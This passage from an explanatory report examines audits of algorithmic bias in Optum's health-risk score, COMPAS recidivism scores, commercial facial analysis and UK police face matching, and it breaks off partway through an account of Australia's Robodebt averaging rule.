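Doctors could have corrected some of the bias, because the score alone did not determine who joined the programme. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If it had enrolled patients at random from among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level, the figure would have been 26.9%. Doctors therefore seem to have corrected only a small part of the bias.

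Cynthia Burghard, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asked whether the tool or the hospital's use of it was to blame. She said in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* that the study covered one medical centre and that good practice was to combine several kinds of information. Optum's replication mostly answers the first point. The second is still partly valid, because the replication examined scores and not enrolment. Some customers, like Vogeli's team, did use other information, so these data can't show how many Black patients nationally missed out on a place.

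It is also unclear how hospitals would have chosen patients without an algorithm. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that auditors should always compare an algorithm with human decisions before assuming it makes things worse. The hospital's enrolment figures don't provide that comparison, because its doctors had already received a list of patients based on the scores.

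### After 2019

Other companies had reason to check their own products, since Obermeyer and colleagues described the use of costs as standard across the industry. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias* (2020), Rode and Leida of Milliman, an actuarial consulting firm, examined two of the firm's models on Medicare data. Both predict costs, but neither uses a patient's past costs as an input. After matching 135,247 Black patients with as many white patients of similar ages, they found almost no gap in health. In the top 3% of scores from one model, Black patients averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and white patients 21.7.

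Rode and Leida suggest that leaving out past costs helped, but their data also fit a simpler explanation. Black and white patients in the matched sample had nearly the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3), but Medicare data showed higher average monthly costs for the Black patients ($978 against $915). The spending gap that had produced the bias at the hospital was absent, at least by this crude comparison. Cost is a poor proxy for need only where spending does not reflect need, and that mismatch may be smaller among Medicare patients. Rode and Leida acknowledge that the test could also have missed some illness because it counted only conditions that appeared in medical claims.

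Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* guides executives, technical staff and regulators in looking for this kind of bias in algorithms already in use. There is less evidence about what happened to Impact Pro itself. In his written testimony of February 2024, Obermeyer stated that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". The Senate Finance Committee's hearing record, *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026), shows that he was more cautious under questioning. He said he had worked unpaid with the company's technical team to rebuild the algorithm, but it was "not totally clear" whether the company now sold the new version or the old one. He also said that no company had publicly disavowed algorithms of this type, and that he had seen no evidence that any had withdrawn them.

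That is weak evidence that the old version survived, because a company could have replaced it without announcing the change. Ron Wyden, the committee's chairman, told colleagues that Obermeyer believed 100 million patients were still victims of biased algorithms, but Wyden had proposed that number himself. Obermeyer had estimated that algorithms of this type affected about 150 million patients a year in 2019, and he gave no figure for 2024. Optum does not appear to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 which version its customers use.

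## Journalists and public records: COMPAS

Obermeyer and colleagues could study Optum's algorithm because they had a hospital's records, but journalists seldom get that kind of access. ProPublica's reporters used Florida's open-records law to get the COMPAS scores of thousands of defendants from a sheriff, and in May 2016 they reported that COMPAS was biased against Black people. Northpointe, the company that made it, denied this and cited figures from the same data. The two sides' figures were compatible, so people still disagree about whether ProPublica discovered a fault.

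### What the scores were for

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. *Machine Bias*, the main ProPublica story (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), describes the company's product, COMPAS. The tool starts from 137 questions, which staff answer from criminal records or put to the defendant. One asks whether a parent ever went to jail. None asks about race, but Brennan said it was hard to avoid questions that correlate with race, such as those on poverty and joblessness, without losing accuracy. Most of the answers don't affect the risk scores. Northpointe, since renamed equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that they measure what help a person needs.

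COMPAS gives each defendant separate scores for the risk of reoffending, of violence and of failing to appear in court. The software adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a scale of 1 to 10 by comparing it with a local population. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

Broward County, which includes Fort Lauderdale, adopted COMPAS in 2008. Its jails were crowded, and the sheriff's office hoped the scores would identify defendants whom judges could safely release before trial. Judges saw the scores when they made that decision. The county also used the scores in deciding how closely to supervise people after release, and recommended electronic monitoring for those with a combined score of 8 or more. Northpointe had developed a separate scale for pretrial release, using data on 2,831 felony defendants, most or all of them from one Michigan county,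 according to Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019). But Broward based pretrial decisions on the score meant for parole, as Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) point out in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*.

The sheriff's office had researchers at Florida State University check the scores. They followed 5,575 people whom the county had scored and released in 2009, and reported the results in *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2010). Among people with a full year of follow-up, 62.7% of the Black defendants and 58.5% of the white defendants in the high-risk group reoffended. In the low-risk group, the figures were 18.2% and 18.8%. The researchers found no significant racial differences and concluded that COMPAS performed well.

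That was a test of calibration, because it compared people of different races who had the same risk level. The researchers did not report how often COMPAS had wrongly flagged people of each race, though they had the scores, races and later arrests needed to calculate it. Other evaluators had not reported this either. New York's study of more than 16,000 people on probation did not cover race, and Northpointe's own 2009 study compared only overall accuracy, which was 67% for Black men and 69% for white men.

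### From 18,610 people to 7,214

In 2014 the US Attorney General, Eric Holder, warned that risk scores might be adding bias to the courts, and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission did not, so ProPublica carried out its own study, which it describes in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters chose COMPAS because it was one of the most popular scores in the country. They chose Broward County because it was large, used the scores before trial and was in a state with strong open-records laws.

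The sheriff's office gave the reporters the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and dropped those assessed at other stages, such as probation. They downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website, along with state prison records, and got jail records from the sheriff. None of these records had an identifying number in common with the scores, so the reporters matched people by name and date of birth, as the Florida State researchers had. They checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%.

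According to Northpointe's guide, the score predicts a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. The journalists therefore defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years of the score, although arrests are an imperfect record of crime. They left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. They also tried to remove everyone without two years of follow-up, but missed some, and ended up with 7,214 defendants.

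Finally, they treated medium and high scores alike as predictions that a person would reoffend, because Northpointe's guide said that both attract more interest from supervising agencies than low scores do. This gave the following counts for Black and white defendants:

| | Low score | Medium or high score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, did not reoffend | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| Black, reoffended | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
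| White, did not reoffend | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
| White, reoffended | 461 | 505 | 966 |

COMPAS had flagged 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23.5% of the white defendants who did not. It had given low scores to 28.0% of the Black defendants who did reoffend and 47.7% of the white defendants who did. When the reporters counted only high scores as flags, the false positive rate for Black defendants was about three times that for white defendants, so the choice of cut-off did not create the disparity.

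ProPublica took its method from a 2006 study by Kevin Whiteacre of the Salvation Army, who had tested a rival score on 532 men in a work-release programme. He found that the score wrongly classed 42.7% of African Americans as high risk, compared with 27.7% of white men, and he urged prisons and jails to run the same check on their own scores. Ten years later Sarah Desmarais, who had reviewed the research on 19 such tools, told ProPublica that she could find no substantial set of US studies on racial bias in them.

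### Why both sides' figures can be right

In its reply, which Barenstein (2019) summarises in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Northpointe grouped defendants by score instead of by outcome and asked how many in each group turned out not to fit their label. Among the defendants whom COMPAS flagged, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a flag meant roughly the same thing for both. ProPublica had published these percentages itself. If anything, they suggest that COMPAS was slightly harsher on white defendants, since those it flagged were a little less likely to reoffend. Low scores show the same pattern, with 35% of low-scoring Black defendants reoffending, against 29% of low-scoring white defendants.

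A short piece of algebra shows how the false positive rates can differ so much when the positive predictive values (PPVs) are so close. Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. If the false negative rate is FNR, the score correctly flags

T = pN × (1 − FNR)

people. PPV is the share of all flags that are correct, so the number of wrong flags is

F = T × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

The false positive rate (FPR) is F divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend. Substituting for F and T gives

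FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

ProPublica's counts fit the formula, as they must:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate, p | 0.514 | 0.394 |
| p/(1 − p) | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| (1 − PPV)/PPV | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 1 − FNR | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Product, which is the FPR | 0.45 | 0.23 |

The first factor depends only on how often each group reoffends, and it is 63% higher for Black defendants. If COMPAS had had its overall PPV of 61% and false negative rate of 37% for both groups, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, so roughly three quarters of the gap would have remained. Lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white rate while keeping their PPV at 63% would have meant missing 62% of the Black defendants who reoffended, rather than the 28% that the score actually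 missed.

The formula comes from the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. It implies that if two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that flags some people correctly and others wrongly cannot have the same PPV, false positive rate and false negative rate in both. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for graded scores. If a score is calibrated in both groups, the average score for reoffenders and the average score for non-reoffenders cannot both be equal across the groups, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect. Both results apply to human judgement as well as software, so a judge who put defendants into risk groups would face the same conflict.

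### An error in the two-year sample

Three years after the story, Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission working in his own time, plotted ProPublica's sample by the date the county had scored each person. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have had two full years of follow-up. ProPublica had correctly removed the people scored after that date who had not reoffended, but it had kept the 998 who had.

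The sample therefore contained too many reoffenders. Removing the 998 lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% and changes the figures by race as follows:

| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |
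| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rates could not change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend, and ProPublica had handled those people correctly. The false negative rates hardly changed, because the extra reoffenders had similar scores to the others. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. The PPVs fell a lot, so that only about half of the people COMPAS flagged reoffended, and the racial gap in PPV grew from four points to six. The correction makes COMPAS look worse at prediction but does not much help either side in the argument about race.

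In *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica's reporters defended one of their analyses by explaining that it included only people with two years of data, but Barenstein shows that the file they had built for that purpose also included people with less. Northpointe used the same data in its rebuttal and did not notice the mistake. Most of the researchers who used the dataset, perhaps the most widely used in the study of algorithmic fairness, apparently missed it too. Barenstein could find the mistake because ProPublica had published its data. He also noticed that 756 people had dropped out of the sample for no clear reason, and he left them out of his own version to keep it comparable with ProPublica's.

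### Age, input errors and secrecy

ProPublica's second argument that COMPAS was biased was based on a regression. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, earlier crimes and whether they went on to reoffend. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) criticize this argument in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*.

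They object to how ProPublica handled age. COMPAS gives younger people higher scores, and Black defendants in Broward were younger, with a median age of 27, compared with 33 for white defendants. ProPublica had sorted everyone into three broad age groups. If scores fall steeply with age within a group, the regression can attribute to race a difference that is due to age.

To find out how COMPAS used age, Rudin and colleagues plotted raw scores, before their conversion to the 1-to-10 scale, against age for everyone in the data. A person with no criminal history before the current arrest should have about the lowest score possible at that age, so the bottom edge of the plot should show the effect of age alone. The formula in Northpointe's guide implied that this edge would be straight, but the edge was curved. The researchers subtracted the curve from the scores and used criminal history to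 predict the remainder. Adding race barely improved the predictions. They concluded that COMPAS depends on race only weakly, if at all, after accounting for age and criminal history.

This weakens ProPublica's regression considerably, though it doesn't prove the opposite. The reconstruction rests on assumptions that only Northpointe can check, and the researchers lacked the answers on work, education and drug use that also feed into the scores. Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin and colleagues answered that it was an equation, and that anyone could have made the same mistake.

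The difference in false positive rates does not depend on the regression, so Rudin and colleagues had to argue against it separately. They tested a rule based only on age, which predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants. In their abstract, they call this rule as "unfair" as COMPAS, which overstates the result, because the gap for COMPAS is about 21 points. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that COMPAS does worse than age alone, but add that a simple model using age and the number of earlier offences has a gap as large as COMPAS's.

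Rudin and colleagues were more worried about mistakes in individual scores. They found people with long records of violence whom COMPAS had placed in the lowest risk group for violence, including one with 22 arrests and 40 charges, among them robbery with a deadly weapon. According to the guide, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score, so they suspected that someone had entered incorrect data or left some out. They could not confirm this without the formula.

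If errors are independent, a 1% error rate would put at least one wrong answer on about three quarters of 137-question forms, and more than one on about 40%. They also warn that even this rate could put several on almost every form, which is too pessimistic. Only 26 or so questions are used in the violence score, and about 23% of people would have an error among those, which is still a lot.

In at least one well-documented case of such an error, a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, was denied parole after a COMPAS assessment that contained a wrong answer, which he noticed only afterwards. He could show that the answer was wrong but not that it had changed his score, because the formula was secret. Northpointe says that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables and the scoring logic. Like Epic's customers, these agencies could have inspected the model, but the people it scored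 could not.

### Whether ProPublica discovered a fault

ProPublica established that, among people who were not arrested again, Black people were much more likely to have received a medium or high score. Nobody has refuted this finding. Whether it shows a fault depends on the standard used to judge the scores, and Broward County does not seem to have stated a standard before it began using them.

COMPAS does not have equal false positive rates, which matter most to a defendant who is not going to reoffend and wants to know whether his race affects his chance of being flagged anyway. It is fairly close to calibrated, which matters more to a judge, who sees only the score and needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. It may treat Black and white defendants with similar ages and records alike, which is what ProPublica's regression was meant to test. Rudin and colleagues care most about whether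 a defendant can check and contest the score, and COMPAS fails on that.

Obermeyer and colleagues also used calibration as their standard when they found bias in Optum's algorithm. Anyone who accepts that standard there has some reason to accept it for COMPAS, provided arrests are a fair measure of crime in both groups. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a score can be calibrated for arrests and still overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit crimes.

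Broward's scores clearly failed a calibration test for sex, but not for race. In the 2010 validation, 19.6% of medium-risk women reoffended within a year, about the same as the rate for low-risk men (19.5%). Six years later, ProPublica found that 47.5% of high-risk women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of high-risk men. Northpointe sold a version of COMPAS for women, but Broward did not use it. The Florida State researchers took their figures to mean that COMPAS predicted better for men, and ProPublica mentioned the difference only in its account of its method. By Northpointe's own standard, this fault was better supported than the racial one, and the sheriff's office had held the evidence since September 2010.

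COMPAS was also not very accurate. ProPublica calculated that it ranked a random pair of defendants correctly 64% of the time, or 66% using the full 1-to-10 scale. That is close to the sepsis model's AUC of 0.63 at Michigan, and below the 0.70 that Northpointe cited as a sign of satisfactory accuracy. Northpointe had published a figure of 68% for general reoffending in 2009, so this weakness was already public. Only 20% of the people with a medium or high score for violence went on to be charged with a violent crime.

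How much the scores affected decisions is less certain. John Hurley, the judge who handled most of Broward's pretrial hearings, told ProPublica that he had not relied on COMPAS for a couple of years. People with higher scores did spend slightly longer in jail before trial, but they may have been poorer and less able to pay bail. Barenstein cites a study by Cowgill that found a noticeable effect at the points where a score moves from one risk level to the next, which is hard to explain by poverty. In Wisconsin, where judges saw the scores at sentencing, the effect was sometimes explicit. After seeing the scores of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower, a judge there rejected his plea deal and gave him two years in prison. When Brennan later testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, the judge cut the sentence to 18 months, saying he would probably have given that without the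 scores.

### COMPAS since 2016

Northpointe rejected ProPublica's claims of racial bias and has not acknowledged a fault. A Broward official promised to look closely at the findings, but the county did not immediately stop using the scores. In 2020, Rudin and colleagues still described the county as using the parole score to make pretrial decisions.

Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge had sentenced to eight and a half years after citing his high COMPAS score, argued that the use of a secret formula violated his right to due process. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument because the scores were only advisory, and it let judges keep using them. It required sentencing reports that contain the scores to carry a written warning that mentions, among other things, that the company keeps the weights secret. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, has pointed out that because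 of this secrecy, the judge who is supposed to use the score with discretion understands it no better than the defence does.

Rudin and colleagues reported that by 2020 Northpointe was trying to publish its model under patent protection, which they called a big change. They still described COMPAS as widely used across the US justice system. It is unclear how many courts have stopped using it since.

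## Testing commercial facial analysis group by group

ProPublica needed Florida's records law to get its COMPAS scores, but an outsider can often test a product sold over the internet just by becoming a customer. Several companies sell facial analysis through a programming interface, which lets a customer's software send a photo and get back an answer, such as whether the face is a man's or a woman's. A tester can collect photos of people whose gender and skin type she knows, submit them, and count the mistakes in each group. She doesn't need the code, the company's permission or years of follow-up data. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021), a review of 62 audits of public-facing algorithms, lists this kind of systematic querying as one of five audit methods. The method doesn't work for systems that outsiders cannot query, such as most of those that decide benefits.

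### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, first noticed a fault by accident while building an art installation that used commercial software to track people's heads, according to MIT News. In written testimony for a US House hearing, *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)* (2019), she recalled that facial analysis software had failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask.

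That was one person's experience with face detection, which is a different task from classification. To test classification systematically, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built their own set of photos for *Gender Shades*, because existing sets contained few dark-skinned women. They used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament and populations at opposite ends of the range of skin colour. Three people, including both researchers, labelled each face by gender and by the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to sort skin into six types. A dermatologist then made the final decision on skin type. The researchers called the first three types "lighter" and the other three "darker". They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each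 covers many shades.

In April and May 2017 they submitted the photos to products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. (Gebru worked at Microsoft's research arm when the paper came out.) The table gives the share of each group whose gender the product got wrong:

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
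| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

The paper describes these error rates as 1 − PPV, but two of its labels seem to be swapped, since the totals are consistent only if the rates are shares of each group's faces.

Photo quality could have explained some of the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, where the photos of lighter- and darker-skinned people came from the same parliament. All of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women, at a rate of 23.8%. This is good evidence against photo quality as the explanation, though the South African photos included only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The researchers did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors. Face shapes, or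 the way women in different countries wear their hair and make-up, might also have differed from those in the photos the companies had trained on.

### How an average hides a group

None of the three companies had published its accuracy on the existing gender benchmarks, but a good overall figure would not have revealed much anyway. IJB-A, a US government benchmark, consisted of 500 public figures whom its makers had chosen to be geographically diverse. Only 4.4% of them were darker-skinned women, and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If IBM's product had made errors at the same rates on 1,000 faces in those proportions, the result would have been:

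| | Faces | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 44 | 34.7% | 15.3 |
| Darker-skinned men | 160 | 12.0% | 19.2 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 202 | 7.1% | 14.3 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 594 | 0.3% | 1.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5.1% | 50.6 |

The overall error rate falls from 12.1% to 5.1% without any change in the software. Even if the product had misclassified every darker-skinned woman, the total would have been below 8%. Testing women and men separately, or darker and lighter skin separately, would have revealed only part of the disparity. IBM's error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people, compared with 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

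### Testing the companies again

In December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name them, and in February 2018 they published it with the names. All three companies had released new versions by that August, when Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji of the University of Toronto repeated the test. The two also tested products from two companies that Gender Shades had not covered: Amazon, which was selling its Rekognition product to police, and Kairos, a small firm that had responded publicly to the first study.

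| Error rate for darker-skinned women | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |

Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men.

Public naming probably made the difference for IBM and Microsoft, which both mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies could also have tuned their products to this kind of portrait, since the paper explained how to rebuild the photo set.

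IBM built a replica and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, against the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. The main reason for the difference seems to be that IBM counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, while the researchers counted every answer.

### Amazon's objections

Matt Wood, a manager at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, replied in *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that police should use only matches with at least 99% confidence and that the researchers had not disclosed their threshold. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, also complained in its *Note to Press* (2019) that the study ignored confidence levels.

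A confidence threshold makes a product look better partly by withholding results that score below it. In the 2017 test, IBM's software had its lowest confidence scores for darker-skinned women, so a high threshold would have withheld many of its wrong answers about them. That is safer, but the product would still have worked less well for them. A threshold also helps only if customers use it. A spokesperson for the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, which used Rekognition, said that it did not set one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*. The office later added that it used the results only as leads.

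Wood also objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version of Rekognition, which Amazon had improved in November 2018. They ran their test three months before that update, on the version customers were using at the time. Buolamwini asked how many customers had since switched. Amazon tested the newer version on more than 12,000 photos and found no significant difference in gender classification between six ethnic groups. Both results could be right, but Buolamwini pointed out that Amazon had given too little information about its photos for anyone to judge.

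Amazon's stronger objection was that the study had tested the wrong task. The study measured how well Rekognition guessed people's gender, but police buy it mainly to identify people. Buolamwini replied that police can use gender to narrow a search and that any software that analyses faces needs testing for bias. Both points are reasonable, but an error rate for gender still does not show how often police would identify the wrong person. A group of 26 researchers, including a former principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division, nevertheless called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. Amazon paused police use in June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States, and IBM left the facial recognition market.

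### From guessing gender to matching faces

A gender classifier assigns one of two labels to a single photo. Identity matching compares two photos and gives them a similarity score, and the user decides how high the score must be to count as a match. Unlocking a phone takes one comparison. A police search compares a photo of an unknown person with every photo in a database, so there are many more chances for error.

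Suppose two photos of different people have a 1 in 10 million chance of scoring above the threshold. (The number is invented, and real systems do not scale this neatly.) A search of 180,000 photos would then have about a 2% chance of producing at least one false match, and a search of 19 million would have an 85% chance. If the software is worse at telling apart the faces of one group, a small increase in the false match rate per comparison can therefore greatly increase the chance that a search produces a false match.

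In 2019 the US standards agency NIST published tests of 189 face-matching algorithms from 99 vendors. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In database searches, African American women were more likely than other groups to get a false positive, as ID Tech Wire reports. NIST had found a disparity in the task that Amazon thought mattered, but it had not tested Amazon's product. Wood had explained that nobody could download Rekognition to test it outside Amazon's servers.

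These figures describe software from 2019, and some later products have done much better. In 2023 the UK's National Physical Laboratory tested the system that London's Metropolitan Police used, made by the Japanese company NEC, and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between demographic groups at the force's settings. That result applies only to that product at those settings. Essex Police nevertheless cited an accuracy figure from the NEC test although it used software from another company, Corsight, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police pause*. When the laboratory tested Corsight's software in March 2026 with a watchlist of 18,000 faces, the software recognised 89% of the people on the list and raised a false alert for 0.017% of the others.

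### The UK police database

British police forces can search about 19 million photos of people in custody through the Police National Database, and they do so about 25,000 times a month. The software comes from the German company Cognitec. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it and published the results in December 2025.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The testers searched for them in a database of about 180,000 real custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own photo was in the database, and without a threshold the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches it was not, so any match above the threshold was false.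 At a threshold of 0.8, the share of these searches that produced a false match was:

| Group | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The figure for all Black volunteers hides almost as much variation as the averages in Gender Shades did. The ratios between groups are less certain because they rest on small numbers. White volunteers account for roughly 1,600 of the searches, so a rate of 0.04% can reflect only about one false match, and the figure for Black women comes from 60 people. Still, the laboratory found the differences between groups statistically significant.

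At a threshold of 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but the software then found only 91.9% of the volunteers in the database, and only 87% of the Black volunteers in it. The laboratory notes that a false match directly affects the person whose custody photo comes up by mistake, who may then become a suspect, and not the unknown person in the search photo.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say which threshold the police were using. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a success rate of over 99% at the operational setting, which seems to rule out 0.9. The rate of false matches could be higher or lower in real searches than in the test. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database and the police often have worse photos, but the real database also contains a different mix of people.

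The police had known about the bias for over a year. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report from internal documents that police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month. Nobody has published how many of the lost leads were correct. In the laboratory's test, a threshold of 0.9 lost only about 8% of the true matches, so either many of the lost leads were false or real search photos score much lower than the volunteers' photos did.

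The Home Office had evidence even earlier. Its own tests in 2022 found more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The fault was therefore known but concealed for most of this period, and the data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only in late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

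Cognitec replied that the police were running version 5.5 of its software when 5.9 was current, and that the updates had significantly reduced bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Unlike Amazon's complaint about versions, Cognitec's reflects badly on the customer, because the laboratory had tested the version the police were using. The Home Office bought a replacement algorithm, which it said could run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and planned to test it in early 2026.

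In the meantime the Home Office relied on people to catch the errors. A trained operator and an investigating officer have to check every potential match and look for other evidence before acting on it. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people they had questioned by mistake. The Home Office also asked the police inspectorate to investigate. A year later the inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. They also found that some investigators did not know a match was only a lead, and some had not made enough further enquiries before acting on one.

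## Appeals, lawsuits and official reviews: Robodebt and MiDAS

People outside a welfare agency learn what its software does when it makes a decision about them, because they can't send it test cases the way Buolamwini and Gebru did with face classifiers. Their usual remedy is to appeal. In the 2010s, agencies using automated systems in Australia and Michigan wrongly accused very large numbers of people of owing money or committing fraud. Many appealed and won, but the Australian government kept using its method for more than two and a half years after a tribunal member ruled it unlawful.

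### Robodebt's averaging rule

Australian benefits for students and unemployed people depend on what a claimant earns each fortnight. Claimants report those earnings to Centrelink, which was then part of the Department of Human Services. Employers report pay to the tax office, usually as a yearly total. From 2015, in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the department used the yearly totals to look for people who had under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department spread a claimant's annual pay evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the average with what she had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the department asked her to prove the average wrong and demanded money back if she could not.

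Suppose a woman earns A$20,800 in 13 fortnights of work and claims a benefit in the other 13, when she earns nothing. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Each fortnight at work | Each fortnight on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Earnings according to the averaging rule | A$800 | A$800 |
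| Correct cut in benefit | no benefit claimed | A$0 |
| Cut under the averaging rule | no benefit claimed | A$350 |

She has reported everything correctly, but under the rule she owes 13 × A$350, or A$4,550. The department also added a 10% "recovery fee" if people did not respond, which would bring her debt to A$5,005.

Averaging works for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. It can also favour the claimant. If the same woman had claimed benefits while working and hidden her pay, the department would have recovered less than she owed.

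Officials had matched tax and benefit records for years without causing this problem. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that the matching produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Staff investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious, and could use legal powers to get pay records from employers. Under Robodebt, the department planned 783,000 interventions in 2016–17 and left claimants to find the records. Some needed payslips from six or seven years earlier, although the tax office required people with simple affairs to keep records for only two years. Shifting the burden of proof to claimants therefore mattered as much as the crude averaging, which would have done little harm if officials had been required to check the results before sending bills.

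### What officials knew before the launch

The government had evidence of the fault before claimants began to complain. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to demand documents, traced this evidence back to 2014. According to a summary of the inquiry's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that year that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with it. The Department of Human Services also compared averaged debts with debts that staff had calculated by hand that year, and just over 95% of them differed. The summary does not say how large the differences were or how many favoured the claimant, so 95% is not the rate of overcharging, but the result was reason enough not to bill people based on an average.

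In January 2015 the Department of Social Services told the Department of Human Services that the plan would need a change in the law. Human Services officials responded by removing the references to averaging from their brief to the minister, Scott Morrison. The submission to a Cabinet committee in March also left out averaging, and included an assurance to ministers that the way the department assessed income would not change.

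### Complaints and the Ombudsman

The department applied the rule by hand from July 2015 and put it online a year later. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in early 2016 that the process did not gather the information needed to calculate a debt properly. Public complaints grew in December 2016, after the full online launch. The #NotMyDebt campaign took up these complaints, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, objected to averaging and to the reversed burden of proof. Alan Tudge, the minister for human services, made the system easier to use but kept both features. He also used information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the Royal Commission later called an abuse of power.

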